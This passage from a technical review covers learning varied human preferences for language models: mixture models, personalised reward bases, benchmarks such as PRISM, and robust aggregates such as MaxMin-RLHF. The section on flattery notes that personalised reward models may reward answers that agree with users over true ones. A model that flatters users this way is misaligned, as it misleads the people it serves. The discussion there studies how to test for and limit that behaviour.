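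The exceptions include populations that matter for the theorem. One is the earlier population with a special response, a mixture of two types in which every win rate is 50%, however many responses there are. This happens only when the shares and the utilities happen to balance exactly, so the population belongs to a set of measure zero.

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers might reasonably assume that such cases don't occur. However, populations close to an exception are also a problem. Translated into utilities, their example compares two populations. In the first, half the people value both A and B at 3 and the other half value both at −3. In the second, half value A at 3 and B at −3, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone values all other responses at 0. Every win rate is 50% in both populations, even though A and B appeal to the same people in the first and to different people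 in the second.

If the groups make up 51% and 49% instead, B wins 50.9% of its comparisons with the other responses in the first population and 49.1% in the second. Telling these rates apart at two standard errors takes about 3,000 comparisons. With shares of 50.1% and 49.9%, it takes about 300,000. Generic identifiability assumes the developer knows the win rates exactly, and it does not limit how much data a particular population requires.

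Fixing the number of types is an even stronger assumption. Assuming two types makes proofs easier, but real annotators don't fall into exactly two types. If there are three, the best two-type fit may describe groups that don't exist. If we add types to avoid this, there are soon more unknowns than win rates.

### Expectation–maximisation and its failures

The usual way to fit a mixture is expectation–maximisation, or EM. It starts with a guess at each type's utilities and share, then repeats two steps:

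1. For each annotator, calculate the probability that they belong to each type, given their choices and the current guess.
2. Refit each type's utilities, weighting every annotator's choices by that probability, and update the types' shares.

If an annotator has made only one choice, y over z, the probability that they belong to type k is w_k·σ(u_k(y) − u_k(z)), divided by the sum of the same expression over all types. In the running example, someone who picks c over a has a 93% probability of belonging to the minority, and someone who picks a has a 99.5% probability of belonging to the majority. These figures are high because both groups have strong preferences and because the calculation uses the true utilities rather than estimates.

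EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can stop at a poor solution. If all the types start with the same utilities, the first step gives every annotator the same probabilities and the second step gives every type the same utilities, so the result is an ordinary single reward model. Different starting guesses can also lead to different answers. Fang and colleagues describe estimation methods for mixtures as mostly empirical, because the likelihood isn't guaranteed to have a single peak.

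EM can also be slow. Zhao and colleagues found that a published variant for rankings took a long time on all but small datasets. They developed a method for two types that matches the frequencies of selected ranking patterns. In their simulations, it was much faster than EM, with competitive accuracy.

A better algorithm doesn't help if the mixture isn't identifiable. The running example has three responses, so two types have five unknowns and there are only three win rates. The following population, with utilities rounded to two decimals, produces the same anonymous comparisons as the original:

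| Response | First type (50%) | Second type (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| b | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| c | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

In the original population, 40% of people love c, and it has the highest average utility. In this one, c is nobody's favourite and has the lowest average utility. Both populations have the same likelihood, so which one EM finds depends only on where it starts, and the output doesn't show that the other exists.

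A published analysis may have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that a 2008 study fitted four voting blocs to an Irish election dataset with five candidates. With four blocs and five candidates, the model isn't always identifiable, and there are too few candidates for the generic result to apply. A different set of blocs could therefore have fitted the votes equally well. Zhao and colleagues don't show that one does, but they think treating the blocs as unique needed justification.

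A developer can look for this problem by running EM from many starting points and keeping every solution that fits about equally well. If the groups' estimated utilities differ between these solutions, the data don't support a claim about the groups, even if every solution predicts new choices accurately. Collecting several comparisons from each annotator would then help more than running EM again, because they provide direct evidence about which preferences occur together in one person.

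## How much can be learned about one person from a few comparisons?

A developer who wants to know what one person values usually has only a handful of that person's choices. These reveal very little on their own, but much more if people differ in only a few ways and the developer can learn those ways from everyone's data.

### The limit for one person alone

Suppose one person compares the same two responses n times, with independent noise and β = 1. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. By the formula that Liu and colleagues give, a single comparison contributes

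σ(Δ)·(1 − σ(Δ))

to the information about the utility gap Δ. This is at most ¼, when the person is indifferent. The standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least one over the square root of the total information, so it cannot be lower than 2/√n. That is 0.63 after 10 comparisons and 0.2 after 100. Strong preferences are harder to measure. For a gap of 3, like the majority's between a and c in the running example, the standard error after 100 comparisons is about 0.47.

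Knowing how gaps are distributed across the population helps estimate one person's gap. If people's gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, partial pooling combines the person's own choices with the population mean and gives those choices at most n/(n + 4) of the weight after n comparisons. That limit is 50% after 4 comparisons, 71% after 10 and 96% after 100.

Finding out which response someone prefers takes less data than measuring how strongly they prefer it. Suppose the developer in the running example asks each new user to compare a with c once, then serves whichever they picked. Average utility is 3.70, compared with 2.0 for the best single response and 3.8 for perfect personalisation. This result depends on the developer already knowing that there are two kinds of people, that both feel strongly, and which question separates them. If the gaps in utility instead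 average zero with a standard deviation of 1, even ten comparisons of a pair identify the preferred response only about 82% of the time.

Users also keep asking about new things. Ten comparisons on one prompt say nothing about the next prompt unless something connects the two.

### A shared basis with personal weights

Most recent methods make that connection by writing each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few common functions:

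rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁·φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_K·φ_K(x, y).

The functions φ₁ to φ_K, called the basis, are the same for everyone, and only the K weights are specific to person i. One function might roughly track brevity and another warmth.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, trace the idea to recommender systems, which fill in a large table of users and items by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain most of it. A language model can write too many responses for each to have its own column, so the basis has to be a function of the text. Training then works as follows:

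1. Collect comparisons, each with an identifier for the person who made it.
2. Fit the basis and all the weights together, by maximising the likelihood of everyone's choices.
3. For a new user, freeze the basis and fit only that person's K weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

A reward that is linear in the 4,096 internal features of a typical language model has 4,096 weights per person, while a shared basis might reduce this to five. With K weights and n comparisons, the typical standard error of a predicted utility gap is at least 2√(K/n) for pairs like those the person has judged. For K = 5, this bound is 1.41 after 10 comparisons and 0.45 after 100. Even with a perfect basis, ten answers give only a rough estimate of the person's preferences, so the choice of questions matters.

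In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) choose each question based on the user's earlier answers. Their method finds the direction in which the user's weights are still most uncertain, then generates two responses that differ in that direction. They report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights.

### What the data identify

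The basis isn't identifiable. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that we can multiply it by any invertible matrix and adjust everyone's weights to compensate, which leaves every reward unchanged.

In the running example, we can use the two groups' utilities for a, b and c as the basis, so that φ₁ = (3, 1.5, 0) and φ₂ = (0, 1.5, 5). The majority's weights are then (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1). We could equally use the sum of these functions, (3, 3, 5), and their difference, (3, 0, −5). The majority's weights would then be (½, ½) and the minority's (½, −½), and every utility would be the same as before. The first basis looks like two kinds of reader and the second like a measure of general quality and a measure of brevity, but because the utilities are identical, people's choices can't favour either description.

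Developers add conventions to stabilise training. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, while Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. These rules narrow the options but don't generally leave only one, so a statement like "this user puts 70% weight on conciseness" needs evidence from outside the fit. The average reward doesn't depend on the choice of basis, and in the example both bases give 1.8, 1.5 and 2.0. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which builds on LoRe, analyses what users have in common separately from how they differ.

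A developer can identify differences in reward between responses to the same prompt if there are enough comparisons, suitably spread across users and response pairs. Consider a table of true utility gaps, with a row for each of N users and a column for each of M pairs. If K basis functions explain the table, it is determined by only K·(N + M − K) independent numbers. With 1,000 users, 2,000 pairs and K = 5, that is 14,975, or about 15 per user. To fill in the rest of the table, the developer needs at least this many known entries, including at least K for each user and K for each pair. A single choice gives only a noisy measurement of an entry, so the developer needs more choices than this.

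Different users must also judge some of the same pairs. If half the users judge one set of pairs and the other half judge a separate set, each half can have its own version of the basis, and there is no way to tell how someone in the first half would judge the second set. Shenfeld and colleagues assume a dataset with several users for every prompt. If the basis depends on features of the text, similar prompts can partly replace this overlap, provided that people's tastes carry over between them.

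Pal, Varshney and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Personalization*, prove a guarantee for a related model in which people share r directions and each person also deviates on up to k of d features. Their algorithm recovers both the shared directions and the individual deviations if the total number of observations grows in proportion to k·d·r⁴ and the number from each person grows in proportion to the larger of k and r³. Doubling the number of shared directions can therefore raise the amount of data the guarantee requires from each person eightfold. The proof covers numerical ratings with normally distributed features, not binary choices, which contain less information.

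### More people or more comparisons each

With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between many people who answer a little and a few who answer a lot. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, bound how far a model's error on the training data can be from its error on the whole population. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the main term is proportional to

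√((V₁/n + V₂)/m),

where V₁ is how much the error varies within a person and V₂ is how much it varies between people. More comparisons per rater shrink only V₁, so the bound never reaches zero unless m grows. If V₁ and V₂ are equal, 100 raters with ten comparisons each give a bound about 2.3 times as large as 1,000 raters with one each.

Taken literally, this favours one comparison per rater, but if nobody answers twice, rater identifiers add no information. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole distribution of types in the population, if utilities are linear in known features and some structural conditions hold. To place a particular person within that distribution, the developer still needs that person's own answers.

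### Results of recent methods

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets, using the same frozen features from an existing reward model each time. They compared it with one shared reward model and with two personalised methods from 2024. Variational preference learning (VPL) compresses a user's comparisons into a short numerical code (a latent variable), which the reward model takes as an extra input. PAL represents each user by an ideal point and scores responses by how close they are to it. The table shows the share of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

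| Data | Comparisons from each new user | One shared model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users, most diverse setting) | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries (20 new annotators) | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM (643 new users) | 3.87 on average | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

A gain of ten points on PRISM from fewer than four comparisons is surprisingly large, since so few answers should get at most half the weight in an estimate, even if they all concerned the same pair. LoRe also had only about 2,500 training comparisons on PRISM and 4,096 features, so fitting even a single shared reward involved more unknowns than data points. Some of the gain may therefore come from how LoRe constrains the fit. The Reddit results also suggest this. When training annotators supplied 150 comparisons each instead of 100, the shared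 model improved by 4.3 points and LoRe by only 0.5, which cut LoRe's lead from 6.2 points to 2.4.

LoRe's accuracy rose steadily as new users supplied more examples, so it was learning something about them. A simple way to check how much would be to give each new user somebody else's weights. If accuracy barely fell, most of the gain would have little to do with the individual.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that, with simulated users, five answers were enough for their personalised reward model to beat a standard one. With real users, responses personalised from ten answers won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default responses. This comparison doesn't show how much personalisation improves on one shared reward model, which could also have beaten the defaults. Barreto and colleagues found that the advantage of their reward features over a non-personalised model grew with the number of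 raters and how much they disagreed, as their theory predicts.

The ranking of the methods isn't settled. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found VPL to be the strongest of four such methods, ahead of LoRe, on XRec, a collection of three datasets with recurring users. However, it measured how much the selected text overlapped with a reference text, which is a different task from predicting choices. Another method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), infers a probability distribution for a new user from a few examples and derives the weights from it. This seems sensible, since a few examples leave much uncertain.

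### Individual variation in PRISM

PRISM is well suited to testing these methods because it has many participants and keeps each person's data separate. The participants held 8,011 live conversations, and the researchers also asked them what they wanted from an AI in general. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new people, uses only the 1,287 participants with at least six conversations. After similar filtering, the Reddit data have only 40 annotators but about 3,750 comparisons from each.

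Because participants held their own conversations, they seldom judged the same pair of responses, so PRISM doesn't provide a simple rate of disagreement between people. The evidence of individual variation is indirect. If personal weights predict a participant's other choices better than shared weights do, that participant's preferences differ from the shared ones in some stable way. LoRe's ten-point gain suggests that such variation is large, but in the follow-up by Kirk and colleagues, personal tuning gained only 3.3 percentage points over pooled tuning.

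Part of the difference may be that LoRe's test comparisons came from the same period as its training data, whereas the returning participants had new conversations two years later. A person's weights can also reflect the subjects they ask about. Someone who mostly asks for medical facts may seem to prefer caution in general, and the model will then misjudge what they want when they ask for a poem.

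### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing reward models can tell which answer suits a particular person. Each of its 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society comes from a different user and has a list of about five things that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the criteria, giving about 4.9 out of 5 to those written to meet them and about 1.5 to those written to avoid them.

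The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash. When given the user's criteria, the same model chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that personalisation is difficult for reward models.

However, the models in the main test received no information about the user, so a score of 76% shows how far general quality can substitute for personal criteria. It is weak evidence of how well a model learns someone's tastes. The annotators also rated the rejected answers somewhat less helpful (4.3 to 4.6) than the preferred ones (4.9 to 5.0), which makes the pairs easier to judge, and the highest-scoring model was the one that had written the answers.

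The tests with user profiles, which contained up to ten of the user's past questions, are more relevant here. Adding the profile directly to the prompt made standard reward models worse, but turning it into a list of likely criteria first restored their accuracy and often improved it. Among the reward models that Ma and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B, profiles helped in 12 of 15 cases. VPL's accuracy on lifestyle questions, for instance, rose from 67.3% to 70.5%. Results with a smaller Llama model were mixed. Since each user appears only once, the benchmark can't measure how accuracy improves with more comparisons from the same person.

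It is also unclear how well a high score predicts a better chatbot. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select responses or train a chatbot. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but the reward model with the lowest accuracy came second in both tests.

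### From individuals back to the average

Personal estimates can also help a developer who wants one shared policy. The developer estimates each person's reward, averages the estimates, and relabels every pair of responses using the averaged reward, r̄. If each new label is the probability σ(r̄(y) − r̄(z)), a single reward model fits the labels perfectly, and standard training recovers r̄. Labels that record only the winner lose the size of the difference in reward. Shirali and colleagues advise averaging one reward model per type, and this method extends their advice to one per person. Averaging still requires people's utilities to be on comparable scales.

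Averaging over many people largely cancels random errors. If each person's estimated gap has an independent error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.41, the average over 1,000 people has a standard error of only about 0.045. A developer can therefore estimate the average well even when the estimate for each person is poor. But averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, such as those from a flaw in the basis or a common habit of picking the longer response.

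Shrinkage causes a less obvious error. Suppose each person in the running example compares a with c several times. The developer gives every gap a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, estimates each person's gap by its most probable value, and averages these estimates over an unlimited number of people.

| Comparisons per person | Estimated lead of c over a |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 |
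| 10 | −0.23 |
| 100 | −0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| True value | 0.20 |

Response a stays ahead until each person has made about 750 comparisons. After ten, most people in both groups have chosen their preferred response every time, so a gap of 5 looks almost like a gap of 3. The prior shrinks the minority's stronger preference more, and adding people doesn't remove this bias because it affects everyone's estimate. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 3 increases a's lead after ten comparisons to 0.35.

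These errors cancel if the prior matches the true distribution of preferences and the developer uses each person's expected gap instead of the most probable one. The estimates then average to the population mean, even with one comparison each. But such a prior already contains that mean, and the developer must learn the prior from the same data, which again raises the question of whether the population's distribution is identifiable. Asking about pairs on which people's choices are less predictable helps, because those choices reveal more about strength of feeling.

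### Whether to personalise

Barreto and colleagues make the case for personalisation with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while giving each answer as often as people prefer it leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A developer who knows which answer each person prefers can avoid both outcomes. In their analysis, personalising with this knowledge can never lower the expected share of people who get the answer they prefer. With limited data, personalising can lower that share, because a personalised model has more to learn. Barreto and colleagues show that when people agree, a shared model may need fewer comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

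Some outcomes can't vary between users. A company issues one public statement, and a family that plans a holiday with a chatbot gets one itinerary. Other responses go to one person but affect someone else, such as a message designed to pressure a colleague. Giving each user what they want doesn't settle these conflicts. One option is to personalise only what mainly concerns the user, such as length, tone and level of detail. The developer still has to choose a shared target for the rest.

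Flattery is a harder problem, because people may prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model fitted to one person's choices will reward such answers. A shared model offers some protection when opinions are divided. If people split into two equal camps, and 95% of each camp prefer the answer that backs their own side, each answer wins about half of the pooled comparisons. Personal reward models would instead favour a different answer in each camp. But a shared model can still learn to reward agreement with whatever opinion appears in the prompt.

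A developer could respond by letting personal weights affect style but not factual claims. This is harder because the choice of basis is not unique. The tendency to reward flattery can be spread over all K functions, so there may be no single "flattery" function to delete. It would be safer to test the resulting rewards directly on pairs of answers, one true and one false but agreeable, and to require every user's reward model to score the true answer higher.

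Personalisation also means keeping a record of what each person likes. Pal and colleagues describe a scheme in which a central server publishes the shared part of the model, with formal limits on what it reveals about any individual, and users can keep their personal weights private.

A new user has no history. The developer can start with the population's average weights, which means using a shared model until the user's first answers arrive. Liu and colleagues describe models that instead predict preferences from information about the person, though this risks treating people as typical of their group. Asking a few questions is more direct but takes the user's time. One well-chosen question is enough in the running example, but someone whose unusual tastes are poorly described by the shared basis could answer many questions and still get the wrong response.

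## What do robust aggregates protect, and can they be estimated?

When one policy has to serve everyone, a developer can still protect people with unusual tastes by choosing a robust aggregate, which gives extra weight to whoever fares worst. This aggregate is harder to estimate than the utility of a large group because the developer has to identify who fares worst, often from little data.

### Four robust aggregates

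Let U_g be the expected utility of group g under a policy. Four aggregates are common:

- The minimum over groups is the smallest U_g.
- Leximin also starts with the worst-off group. If two policies tie there, it compares the next worst-off group, and so on.
- The average of the worst share is the mean utility of, say, the 10% of people who fare worst. At 100% it equals the ordinary average.
- The Nash product multiplies the groups' utilities, weighted by group size, so it is zero if any group gets zero.

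Leximin fixes a flaw in the minimum, which depends only on the worst-off group's value. Suppose the running example had a fourth response that the majority values at 1.5, the same as b, and the minority values at 3. This response and b both have a minimum of 1.5, so they tie, although switching from b would help the minority and hurt nobody. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes the same problem with weighted sums, where the best policy may miss an improvement on an objective with zero weight even if it would not worsen the others.

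With the original three responses, choosing a with probability p and c otherwise gives the majority an expected utility of 3p and the minority 5(1 − p). These are equal at p = 5/8, where each group gets 1.875, compared with 1.5 from b.

| Target | Best single response | Best lottery | Majority gets | Minority gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | c | c always | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Minimum or leximin | b | 62.5% a, 37.5% c | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
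| Average of the worst half | b | 62.5% a, 37.5% c | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| Nash product | b | 60% a, 40% c | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.88 |

The max-min lottery lowers average utility by only 0.125 compared with always writing c. But its 1.875 is an expected utility, which nobody gets from a single answer. On any one prompt, a member of the minority has a 62.5% chance of receiving an answer they value at zero. That may be acceptable for someone who asks many similar questions, but b arguably protects them better when they have a single important question.

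Averaging utility over only the worst-off share of people can also select a response that neither the worst case nor the full average would select. Among single responses, b scores highest if the share is below 80%, a if it is between 80% and 90%, and c if it is above 90%.

### Conflict between groups and errors in the reward model

In this literature, "robust" can also mean guarding against errors in the reward model. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model with several output heads, each of which gives a mean and a standard deviation for the reward. It treats the head with the smallest standard deviation as the best guess, and trains the policy to maximise a weighted mix of that guess and the worst case over the heads.

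The idea was first tested on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. A policy trained on one reward model failed to find the best responses, but it succeeded when that model was given 40% of the weight and the worst case among three others was given 60%.

Yan and colleagues list disagreement between annotators as one cause of poor reward models, but the method won't protect minorities if every head learns from the same pooled comparisons in the standard way. With unlimited data, each head in the running example would rank option a first, so the minimum over heads would also favour a and the minority would get nothing. Taking the minimum guards against uncertainty about one reward, so a developer who wants to protect groups from each other needs a separate reward for each group.

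### MaxMin-RLHF

The method that Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024 is the starting point for much of the later work. They motivate it with a lemma about single reward models. Pooled training learns the population's choice probabilities, which are the groups' probabilities weighted by size. With two groups, the distance between a group's own probability and the pooled one is therefore

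(1 − the group's share) × (the difference between the groups).

In the running example, the pooled probability of choosing a over c is 38 percentage points from the majority's and 57 from the minority's.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference in choice probabilities implies a difference in rewards. The lemma states that the parameters of the single reward model differ from the group's own by at least

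ε(1 − s)/(4D),

where s is the group's share and D limits the size of the features that describe a response. The number ε measures how distinctive the group is, as the extra distance between its choices and those of a reference group, compared with any other group. A theorem then turns this into a lower bound on how much reward the group loses compared with a policy trained for it alone.

A max-min policy also leaves such a loss, since the minority would get 5 from its own policy but gets 1.875 from the max-min lottery. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that a single reward can satisfy everyone, but it doesn't show that a developer should maximise the minimum. That choice rests on a view about fairness, which Chakraborty and colleagues take from Amartya Sen's account of the egalitarian rule.

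The method has two stages. The first learns a fixed number of groups and their rewards, using a form of expectation–maximisation that assigns each annotator entirely to the group whose reward model fits their choices best. The second trains the policy by repeating two steps:

1. Compute each group's expected reward under the current policy and find the lowest.
2. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

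The first stage requires comparisons linked to annotators. The second requires a common zero point for the groups' utilities, and people's choices don't reveal one. In the running example, a policy that mostly writes response *a* leaves the minority worst off, so the next updates move it towards response *c*. Once the policy writes *c* too often, the majority is worst off and the updates move it back towards *a*. With small steps, the policy ends up close to the 5/8 lottery.

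In the first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated 80% majority that wanted positive sentiment and a 20% minority that wanted brevity. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and short ones. This is an easy case because a review can be both positive and short.

A larger experiment used the language model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups. The grouping stage assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. Each cell in the table gives the win rate for the worse-off group, followed by the unweighted average of the two groups' win rates.

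| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 58.8% | 52.0%, 54.0% | 45.1%, 50.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 55.3% | 53.7%, 53.9% | 46.0%, 50.0% |
| P3 | 55.6%, 56.7% | 52.6%, 54.2% | 45.0%, 50.5% |

The comparison with equal groups is probably the fairest, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe running the grouping stage on evenly divided users. In that comparison, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the worse-off group is between 0.8 and 5.5 points, but a single win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. The average also rose, which is possible because ordinary training doesn't maximise the average either.

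### The worst group's training loss

DPO has no separate reward model, so a developer can't take the minimum reward across groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, therefore look for the policy that minimises the largest DPO loss of any group. They call the method GRPO, an abbreviation also used for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

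Each training step draws one comparison. If the policy's loss on it is high, the algorithm raises the weight of the group it came from, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight, with a correction to keep groups with little data from being underweighted. Ramesh and colleagues prove that when only the model's last layer is trained, the gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

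They tested the method on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one. They used IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Compared with ordinary IPO, the robust version lowered the loss and raised the accuracy on the country where the model did worst, and it narrowed the gap between countries. It did this by giving more weight to the two countries on which the model started out worst.

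However, the prompt in this method names the group, so the model can answer differently for each country. It doesn't have to settle on one answer for all of them, but it has limited capacity to learn each country's preferences. The method therefore mainly guards against learning one group's preferences badly.

A low loss also doesn't mean that a group is well off, because the loss measures how well the model predicts the group's choices. Suppose a model takes group membership as an input and estimates everyone's utilities in the running example exactly. Its average loss over the three pairs is still 0.38 for the majority and 0.22 for the minority, because the majority's choices are less predictable. The algorithm would put extra weight on the majority, even though the model's estimates for that group are already exact.

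If the model doesn't take the group as an input, the result can be worse. The shared reward that minimises the larger of the two losses is 0.05 for a, 0.04 for c and −0.09 for b. Both groups have a loss of 0.69, which is barely better than random guessing. When λ is small enough, a policy trained on this reward produces response a almost every time, and the minority gets almost nothing. Weighting the groups' losses changes how much each group's votes count, but training still ranks responses by a Borda score.

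In Ramesh and colleagues' simulations with 300 comparisons, the robust method reduced both the worst group's loss and its lost reward. They expect little benefit when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and they warn that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance.

### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone, so the estimate is poor when the group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) instead uses a shared basis, as personalised methods do, with the same learned features for all groups and separate weights for each group.

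They compared the two methods on film reviews and school maths problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted mostly positive sentiment, with some brevity. For the maths problems, both groups cared somewhat about correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. Simulated scores served as the groups' true utilities. The table gives the lower-scoring group's mean score, followed by the population average, calculated from the published group scores.

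| Task | Minority's share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.445, 0.446 | 0.687, 0.693 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.523, 0.553 | 0.725, 0.745 |
| Maths | 1% | 0.239, 0.403 | 0.310, 0.595 |
| Maths | 10% | 0.194, 0.536 | 0.293, 0.558 |
| Maths | 15% | 0.317, 0.505 | 0.277, 0.492 |
| Maths | 20% | 0.296, 0.477 | 0.270, 0.533 |

Sharing features helped both groups in the film task. In the maths task, sharing helped the minority when that group made up 10% of the population or less, but hurt it at 15% and 20%. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs, because MaxMin-RLHF's score for the maths minority was lower at a 5% share (0.137) than at 1%, and it is hard to see why more data should hurt.

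Errors in the learned rewards mattered. A max-min policy trained on the true scores gave the film minority 0.808, while with learned rewards and a 1% minority, MaxMin-RLHF reached 0.590 and SharedRep-RLHF 0.687.

Mukherjee and colleagues mostly judge success by the minority's score, but the minority isn't always the worst-off group. In the film task, the majority scored lower under MaxMin-RLHF at every split they tried. In a third test, on chatbot dialogue with a 1% minority, sharing features raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. This result is worse by the max-min standard because the majority was already the worse-off group.

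Their theory also overstates how accurately rewards can be estimated for tiny groups. It bounds the error in every group's reward by a term that shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. This bound can't hold for a group that supplied no comparisons, because the developer would have no evidence about that group's weights on the shared features.

### Bias in an estimated minimum

Even if each group's estimate is right on average, the minimum of the estimates is too low on average. Suppose ten groups all have a true utility of 1 under a fixed policy, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard error of 0.2. The expected minimum is about 0.69, because taking the minimum selects the estimate with the most negative error.

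Small groups have the noisiest estimates, so they are often selected as the worst off. Suppose all ten groups are equally well off. Nine have estimates with a standard error of 0.05, and the tenth, with 1/64 as many comparisons as each of the others, has a standard error of 0.4. The tenth group will then have the lowest estimate about 43% of the time. When it does, MaxMin-RLHF would steer the policy towards a group that needs no special help, using the least reliable of the ten reward models.

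When the groups do differ, a simple calculation limits the risk of picking the wrong one. Suppose the worst-off of G groups is at least Δ below every other, and all the estimates have independent normal errors with standard error s. The chance of a mistake is at most

(G − 1)·Φ(−Δ/(s√2)).

For ten groups and Δ = 0.2, keeping this below 5% requires a standard error of about 0.056. That takes roughly 13 times as many comparisons as a standard error of 0.2.

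Mukherjee and colleagues give a bound for the max-min procedure as a whole. In their analysis, the number of comparisons sufficient to identify the worst-off group grows roughly as one over the fourth power of an entropy gap between groups, so halving the gap multiplies that number by about 16. Entropy here measures how evenly a group's ideal KL-penalised policy spreads its probability over responses. The proof relies on a lemma that the worst-off group always has the highest entropy.

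This lemma doesn't hold in general. If we subtract 10 from all of one group's utilities, that group becomes the worst off, but its ideal policy and entropy stay the same. The bound therefore applies only when the group with the lowest utility also has the highest entropy.

There are several ways to reduce the bias:

- Partial pooling helps, but it can hide a small group that really is badly off.
- A developer can use half the data to choose the lowest group and the other half to estimate its utility. This removes the effect of selection from the estimate, but the chosen group may still be the wrong one.
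- The average of a larger worst share is less sensitive to one unlucky estimate. With ten equally well-off groups and standard errors of 0.2, the five lowest estimates average about 0.85.

Mukherjee and colleagues also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward. The penalty makes the policy more cautious, but it is the same for every group, so it doesn't change which group looks worst off.

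Collecting more comparisons from small groups addresses the cause. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses welfare functions to decide how to divide a feedback budget among groups. It cites earlier work on minimax sampling, which spreads observations across groups with the worst case in mind.

### Priority for the worst-off and its limits

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for priority to the worst-off in 1971. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, since they might end up there. Harsanyi objected that this is far too cautious and argued that such a person should maximise average utility. Derek Parfit later described a milder view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, but benefits to everyone else still count.

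For language models, the argument is strongest when a bad answer does serious harm, as with the students who lose a grant because a chatbot stopped mentioning it. It is weaker for matters of taste, because Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions of a society, and the group that likes a response least may be well off in every other respect. A developer must also decide whether to take the minimum on each prompt or over all of a group's prompts, where gains on some can offset losses on others.

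The minimum doesn't account for how many people are in each group or how much the other groups lose, so one extreme group can determine the result. Suppose 1% of people value a, b and c at 0, and the developer adds a bland response d that everyone values at 0.2. The max-min policy then always produces d, which raises the 1% from 0 to 0.2 but lowers each of the other 99% from 1.875 to 0.2. Leximin gives the same result.

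The other two aggregates limit the small group's influence. A policy that maximises the Nash product writes d only about 1.1% of the time, close to the group's share of the population. One that maximises the average of the worst 10% never writes it, because nine-tenths of the people in that average would lose much more than the rest would gain. Both aggregates therefore give little help to a tiny group with a serious complaint. Under the Nash product, the 1% get an expected utility of about 0.002.

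People may also misreport their preferences to influence the model, as *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) discusses. The minimum seems especially vulnerable to misreporting, since training follows whichever group appears worst off.

### Compromises between the minimum and the average

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends building Nash or egalitarian welfare into reward modelling to make results fairer between groups. As *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* observes, however, the behaviour of such methods depends strongly on the welfare function. One standard family of functions contains the average, the Nash product and the minimum:

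W = (Σ_g s_g·U_g^ρ)^(1/ρ),

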